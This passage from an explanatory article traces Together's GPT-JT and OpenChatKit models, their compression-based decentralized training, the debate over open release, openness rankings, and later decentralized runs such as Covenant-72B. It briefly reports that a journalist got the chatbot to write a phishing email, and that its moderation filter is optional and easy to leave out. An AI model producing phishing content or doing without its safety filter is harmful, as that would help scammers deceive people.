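Together reported that training ran 93.2 percent as fast as it would have on a 100 Gbps data-center network. A job that took 100 hours on that network would take about 107, a smaller slowdown than the 30 percent Yuan gave for GPT-JT. Stronger compression probably explains part of the improvement. Larger batches may explain more, since they give the machines more computing to do between exchanges. According to Together's model card, *Pythia-Chat-Base-7B-v0.16*, the batches for the later 7-billion-parameter model were four times the size of GPT-JT's. Together did not give the larger model's batch size in its launch post.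 It also did not explain whether it had measured or estimated the data-center speed.

The 93.2 percent figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether compression made the model worse. The best available evidence on that is in Yuan's slides from June 2023, which plot the training loss of GPT-NeoX-20B during instruction tuning with full communication and with 100-fold compression. He presented the plot as evidence that the compression methods work well together. But training loss is only an indirect measure of how good a chatbot is, and Together did not release a second chatbot trained without compression for comparison.

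### Whose computers?

Sources describe the training hardware differently. In the launch post, Together wrote that it had trained both models on the Together Decentralized Cloud, "a collection of compute nodes from across the Internet". In its March 2023 report on the release, TechCrunch described computers supplied by volunteers. Yuan's slides describe a network of idle computers at academic institutions.

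These descriptions may all fit some part of the pool, but according to the launch post, Together fine-tuned the chat model "exclusively" in a "green zone" of computers that it called 100 percent carbon negative. The only partner it named for such computers was Crusoe Cloud, a commercial provider. Yuan's slide is poor evidence about where Together trained OpenChatKit, because its totals of 60,000 GPU-hours and ten open models match the HELM tests that the company ran on the pool in 2022.

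The memory requirement is also evidence against training on volunteers' home computers. The slow links carried data-parallel traffic between full copies of the model, and by Together's figures each copy needed around 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, far more than a gaming PC has. The model most likely trained on a few groups of data-center GPUs, with slow links between the groups. Together did not specify how many groups there were or whether they were in different places. The moderation model and the 7-billion-parameter chat model each trained on eight A100s.

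### How well the chatbot worked

Together compared the chat model with its base model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on HELM and reported higher scores, especially in question answering, extraction and classification. In its chart of the results, Together marked the tests whose data also appeared in the fine-tuning set. The overlap was considerable, and included Natural Questions, which is part of both OIG-43M and HELM. The comparison supports the claim that fine-tuning improved the base model on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show how the chat model ranks against ChatGPT.

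Together was open about the model's weaknesses. The chatbot could invent facts when it had no text to consult, and it was trained on too little source code to program well. It sometimes repeated itself and often kept answering about the old topic after the user changed the subject. It also could not write long creative texts such as essays or stories.

Even Together's showcase examples contain mistakes in summarizing and extracting information from a given text, which were supposed to be the chatbot's strengths. Given an article in which a writer praises Apple's AirTag as a luggage tracker, the chatbot attributed the recommendation to "a new report" that the article never mentions. In another example, the user pasted an email about three product plans and asked for a table with four columns, but the chatbot produced five, numbering the options twice.

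Outside testers found similar limits. In a short test for The Decoder's article *OpenChatKit*, the chatbot was less eloquent than ChatGPT and gave much shorter answers, partly because the demo capped them at 256 tokens. But it replied faster and coped with switching between languages. TechCrunch's reporter got it to make false statements, a weakness Together had already disclosed. The reporter also got it to write a phishing email, which raised the question of whether Together should have released the model so openly.

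### The argument over safety

Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive, defended the release in the TechCrunch article, arguing that letting people inspect a model reduces its risks and that secrecy is a poor form of security. The reporter objected that the filters were optional and that users could ignore the terms of use.

Both objections are valid. The moderation model is a separate program, and the basic command in the project's instructions includes only the chat model, so a user who wants no filter can leave it out. The model card for the 7-billion-parameter version bans phishing, propaganda, harassment and other misuse, but makes the user responsible for complying. The card also lists the model under the Apache license, which places no limits on what people may do with it.

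Prakash's argument comes from computer security, where publishing code lets outsiders find flaws and the owner repair them. This openness works when the people running the software want it to be safe. It may well help a company that uses OpenChatKit for customer support, since the company can test the moderation model and retrain it. It does much less against someone who downloads the model to write scams. Together could fix a flaw in the next version, but it could not withdraw the copies people already had. Some improvements might even help the scammer, since a model that writes better emails can probably write better phishing emails too.

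Writing for LAION, Ontocord and Together, Nguyen and colleagues made the related argument that keeping models and data private slows safety research, because outsiders cannot study the harms or propose solutions. They also noted that open projects had nothing on the scale of ChatGPT's safety systems, and that hardly anyone had documented how such safeguards performed in real products. OpenChatKit helped by giving researchers a filter and training data to work with, even if the filter was easy to remove. But researchers could have studied the moderation model without the public release of a chat model, so this argument supports opening the safety tools more strongly than opening everything.

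The project's intended users were also unclear. The card for the smaller model describes it as "intended for research purposes". But SambaNova, an AI hardware company, announced it would offer the larger one to business customers. It quoted Prakash as saying Together had built OpenChatKit "to enable anyone to fine-tune chat models for their own application".

These arguments came from Prakash and the partner organizations. Neither launch post quotes Zhang on misuse, and the model cards include no statement from him. The closest thing in his published work is the 2022 scheduling paper's warning about cheap, uncontrolled computing. That warning is about who can train a model, while the OpenChatKit dispute was about who can use one after its release.

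## How others responded and what happened to the claims

### First reactions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought GPT-JT might change who gets to build AI. In *Import AI 311*, he argued that a few groups with big, centralized computers had defined much of the field, and that people with less computing power had always struggled to catch up. He saw GPT-JT as a sign that "distributed collectives" could pool their computers over poor internet links and train models together. He called this "an attack on the political economy of AI", and The Decoder repeated the phrase in its report on the model.

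The Decoder left out Clark's reservation. He found it "a lot less clear" that such groups could match the giants' models, because GPT-JT was tiny, and he thought the implications would be huge only if the technique scaled. He also suggested that US export controls, which had cut China off from the most advanced GPUs, might matter less if the country could pool the computers it had.

Even so, Clark drew broad conclusions from one fine-tuning run on eight GPUs that Together had picked. The AI researcher Jim Fan presented GPT-JT as a way for people to contribute their own computers, but the computers in Together's pool belonged to organizations.

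Someone posted the scheduling paper by Yuan and colleagues, with a link to GPT-JT, on the forum of LibreTranslate, an open-source translation program. One user called it a neat concept but was "missing the practical point". Another explained that single GPUs on the rental site Vast.ai cost much less than Google's but have only ordinary internet connections. The first user accepted this, although Together had published no cost comparison for GPT-JT.

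Other people wanted to try the method themselves. In *Training code*, a discussion thread on the model's page, the Hugging Face employee philschmid asked Together to share its training code. A Together employee replied that the company would release the core algorithm "in the next week or two". Three later requests in the thread went unanswered.

Together did publish related code elsewhere. The OpenChatKit repository includes code for training the 20-billion-parameter chat model, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, and the CocktailSGD code is public. But GPT-JT probably used an earlier version of CocktailSGD, so neither release is necessarily the code Together ran in November 2022. The company seems to have kept its promise late and only in part.

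### A ChatGPT clone, "a few years behind"

Clark called OpenChatKit an "open source ChatGPT clone" in his *Import AI 320* headline, but added that it was a few years behind the state of the art. ChatGPT was then less than four months old, so he presumably meant the underlying language model.

Clark tried OpenChatKit and thought it "quite good". When he asked for a story about sentient clocks in the style of Jorge Luis Borges, it described brass and copper clocks with distinct personalities. Meta's OPT, which has 175 billion parameters but no instruction training, responded to the same prompt by repeating that it was a clock and then that it was not. Clark admitted that a more careful prompt would have got a much better story out of OPT. The comparison is only an anecdote, but like GPT-JT's results on RAFT, it suggests that the right training data can make up for a large difference in size.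 OpenChatKit failed one of Clark's favorite test questions, how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

Clark expected something better than OpenChatKit soon. The weights of Meta's LLaMA models had just leaked, and he predicted that somebody would use them to replicate ChatGPT within a couple of months. The largest LLaMA model had about three times as many parameters as OpenChatKit's base model and was trained on more data. Stanford's Alpaca and the chatbot Vicuna, both built on LLaMA, appeared before the end of March 2023.

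Together changed course as well. Zhang told Latent Space in 2024 that LLaMA had changed how people thought about open models and that they had begun "to see hope". Meta had described LLaMA's training data in detail but had not released it, so Together tried to rebuild the dataset in public, under the name RedPajama.

### How open was OpenChatKit?

"Open source" can mean anything from a downloadable model to a fully documented one. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) surveyed 15 alternatives to ChatGPT and found that few shared their instruction data and none had a peer-reviewed paper. The survey grew into a public table with 14 criteria. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) explains the scoring, which gives one point for open, half a point for partly open and none for closed.

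The project rated the smaller OpenChatKit model, with 7 billion parameters, as follows:

| Area | Open | Partly open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Source code, base model's data, base model's weights, fine-tuning data, license | None | Fine-tuned weights |
| Documentation | Code, architecture | Preprint, model card, data sheet | Peer-reviewed paper |
| Access | Software package | None | Programming interface (API) |

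The model's total is 9.5 points out of 14. In the last version of the table, which covers more than 40 systems, it shares fourth place with LAION's Open Assistant and a model called OpenChat. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, leads with 12.5 points, while Meta's Llama 2 has 3 and ChatGPT has half a point.

The "closed" mark for the fine-tuned weights is odd, since anyone can download them. Open Assistant's downloadable model got the same mark. The criterion covers "RL weights", so the raters may have been looking for separate weights from a reinforcement-learning stage, which OpenChatKit never had. The mark for the missing paper is easier to understand, because the CocktailSGD paper, which passed peer review at ICML, is about the training method, not the chatbot.

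OpenChatKit scored well mainly because Together and its partners disclosed the training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that most models in the bottom half of their table had only generic descriptions of their datasets. A high score does not mean that the data is accurate or that its legal status is settled.

The project's successor covers the larger chat model. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT-NeoXT* entry links to evidence on these criteria:

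- the base model's data and the fine-tuning data
- the fine-tuned weights and the training code
- the hardware architecture
- the model card and the data sheet

It also lists the Apache license on the weights. It has no links for the base model's weights, the code documentation, a preprint or a paper. A missing link does not always mean that something is closed. EleutherAI, for example, had published the base model's weights. Some of the links are also doubtful. The training code link leads to OpenDataHub, the repository for contributed datasets, but the code is in the OpenChatKit repository.

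### Together becomes a cloud company

By early 2024, Together was renting out computing power. Prakash told Latent Space that the company had built its cloud by combining data centers around the world. Customers were running more than 20 large model-building projects on its 7,000 to 8,000 GPUs.

Zhang called the infrastructure "disaggregated" rather than "federated", a word he thought had lost its precise meaning through overuse. When one of the hosts objected that most clouds are disaggregated, Zhang answered that Amazon's customers still know which region they are in. Together wanted to provide one dependable layer that hid from users where the machines were and how they differed in type and reliability.

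A disaggregated cloud can draw on many sites overall while running each customer's job inside a single data center, on fast links. GPT-JT addressed a different problem, so the success of such a cloud is not evidence that decentralized training works.

Zhang thought all ideas should be open and said this was why Together publishes papers. But the company had not released some software that was useful only to somebody building a disaggregated cloud, because it was too busy building its own cloud. Zhang also thought researchers could get GPUs more easily than a year earlier, because institutions such as Hessian AI in Germany were buying clusters and letting others use them.

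Together has since grown much larger. In July 2026 it announced an $800 million investment that valued it at $8.3 billion and reported that over a million developers use it, according to a company profile by the conference organizer AI Engineer. It runs and fine-tunes open models for customers and rents out GPU clusters. Zhang is still its chief technology officer.

### Decentralized training elsewhere

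Other organizations kept trying to train single models over the internet. Many built on DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023. DiLoCo has machines train locally for long stretches so that they communicate less often, whereas CocktailSGD mostly reduces the size of each message.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's machines could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of machines. Using eight machines instead of one is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less compute, and Epoch AI extrapolated that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a centralized run.

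The main runs since GPT-JT differ in the kind of training and in who could take part:

| Run | Training | Parameters | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT (2022) | Fine-tuning | 6 billion | Four workers from Together's pool, eight A100s in all |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | From scratch | 10 billion | Approved contributors, up to 112 H100s |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | More than 800 nodes |
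| Covenant-72B (2026) | From scratch | 72 billion | Anyone with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | From scratch | 8.6 billion | Anyone; 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs |
| Orion-100B (2026) | From scratch, early stage | 100 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centers |

The start-up Prime Intellect made both INTELLECT models. For INTELLECT-1, the machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI rated the finished model roughly equal to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model from the same period that took a similar amount of computing. This suggested that decentralized training carried no obvious penalty at a modest scale.

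Reinforcement learning suits slow links better. In INTELLECT-2, most of the machines only generated answers to problems, and the scores of those answers guided the model's updates. A machine can generate useful answers with a copy of the model a few steps out of date, so it doesn't have to wait for each update. But the run started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

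### Letting strangers join

Together knew who owned its machines, but a project that lets anyone join also has to deal with participants who make mistakes or cheat. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that paid contributors through a blockchain and used a program called Gauntlet to check their work. Gauntlet tests whether a contributor's update reduces the model's errors on a small sample of text. It also gives a negative score to an update that improves the model more on other data than on the data assigned to that contributor, because the contributor may have copied someone else's work.

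At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with an average of 17 contributing to each update. They trained for 30 steps between exchanges. From every 4,096 changes, a participant sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, the reduction is

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times.

Together measured GPT-JT's reduction of about 50 times against 16-bit numbers. Against the same baseline, Covenant's messages were 73 times smaller. Participants sent them only once every 30 steps, so total traffic fell by a factor of about 2,200.

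Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is still about 2 gigabytes and would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. Perhaps the limit applied to each GPU instance instead of each participant. The run may still have been efficient, but probably not on the connection described.

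The model is respectable by the standards of a few years earlier. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. It trailed LLaMA-2-70B on most of the other tests, including HellaSwag (80.6 percent to 84.3). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thought the model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

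"Anyone" also needs qualifying, since few people own eight B200s. Pluralis-8B came closer to having people contribute their own computers. According to *Agora* (2026), contributors trained the model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, with help from a few machines run by the organizers. In smaller tests, training still worked when some machines were up to ten times faster than others. It got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the organizers removed the failing ones.

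An earlier system from Pluralis, the company behind the run, splits the model's layers between machines and compresses the activations by a factor of up to 100, according to Epoch AI. This lets GPUs with little memory take part. Zhang and his colleagues worked on the same problem in their two 2022 NeurIPS papers, though the GPT-JT run probably did not test their solutions.

Orion-100B also splits the layers, over 16 stages. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data-center setup. Cruz calls the hardware "globally distributed", but TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* places all 48 GPUs in the United States. Cruz describes it as an early training run, so it is better evidence about speed than about the quality of a finished model.

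Later teams have not always credited Zhang's research. Epoch AI mentions CocktailSGD as an example of combining rounding with selection, and describes Covenant's method, SparseLoCo, as similar. Both methods also save unsent changes for later. Yet Lidin and colleagues cite no paper by Zhang. His work may still have influenced them indirectly through the separate paper that introduced SparseLoCo, but the resemblance doesn't prove this because the older *Qsparse-local-SGD* had already combined these techniques.

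### The distance from the frontier

A common estimate is that training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, GPT-JT took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations and Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³, or 3,700 times as many. The technique has partly met Clark's condition that it had to scale.

But the leading companies have scaled up too. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. The largest decentralized runs from scratch still used around 1,000 times less computing than models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs, and Pluralis-8B falls below it. The biggest change in 2026 was in who could join decentralized runs.

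Epoch AI thought bandwidth was unlikely to stop decentralized training from growing further, and that the main difficulty was gathering enough computers. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's could reach the frontier. Epoch AI still thought decentralized projects were unlikely to catch up this decade.

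Meanwhile, large companies have adopted distributed training, partly because a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explores linking several smaller data centers near power plants with spare capacity. OpenAI and Google had already used more than one data center to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). In each case one company controls all the machines, so spreading them out does not reduce the concentration Clark described in 2022.

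For governments, who owns the machines matters more than how far apart they are. Clark had already warned in his piece on OpenChatKit that rules are harder to apply to scattered computers than to centralized ones. By 2025 he was arguing more broadly that distributed training could undermine AI policies that assume only a few companies can train powerful models. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gave a less worried assessment, partly because training over long distances is less efficient. Epoch AI's figures support both views. Regulators who watch large data centers can still detect frontier training, but they could miss the training of a model the size of Covenant-72B.
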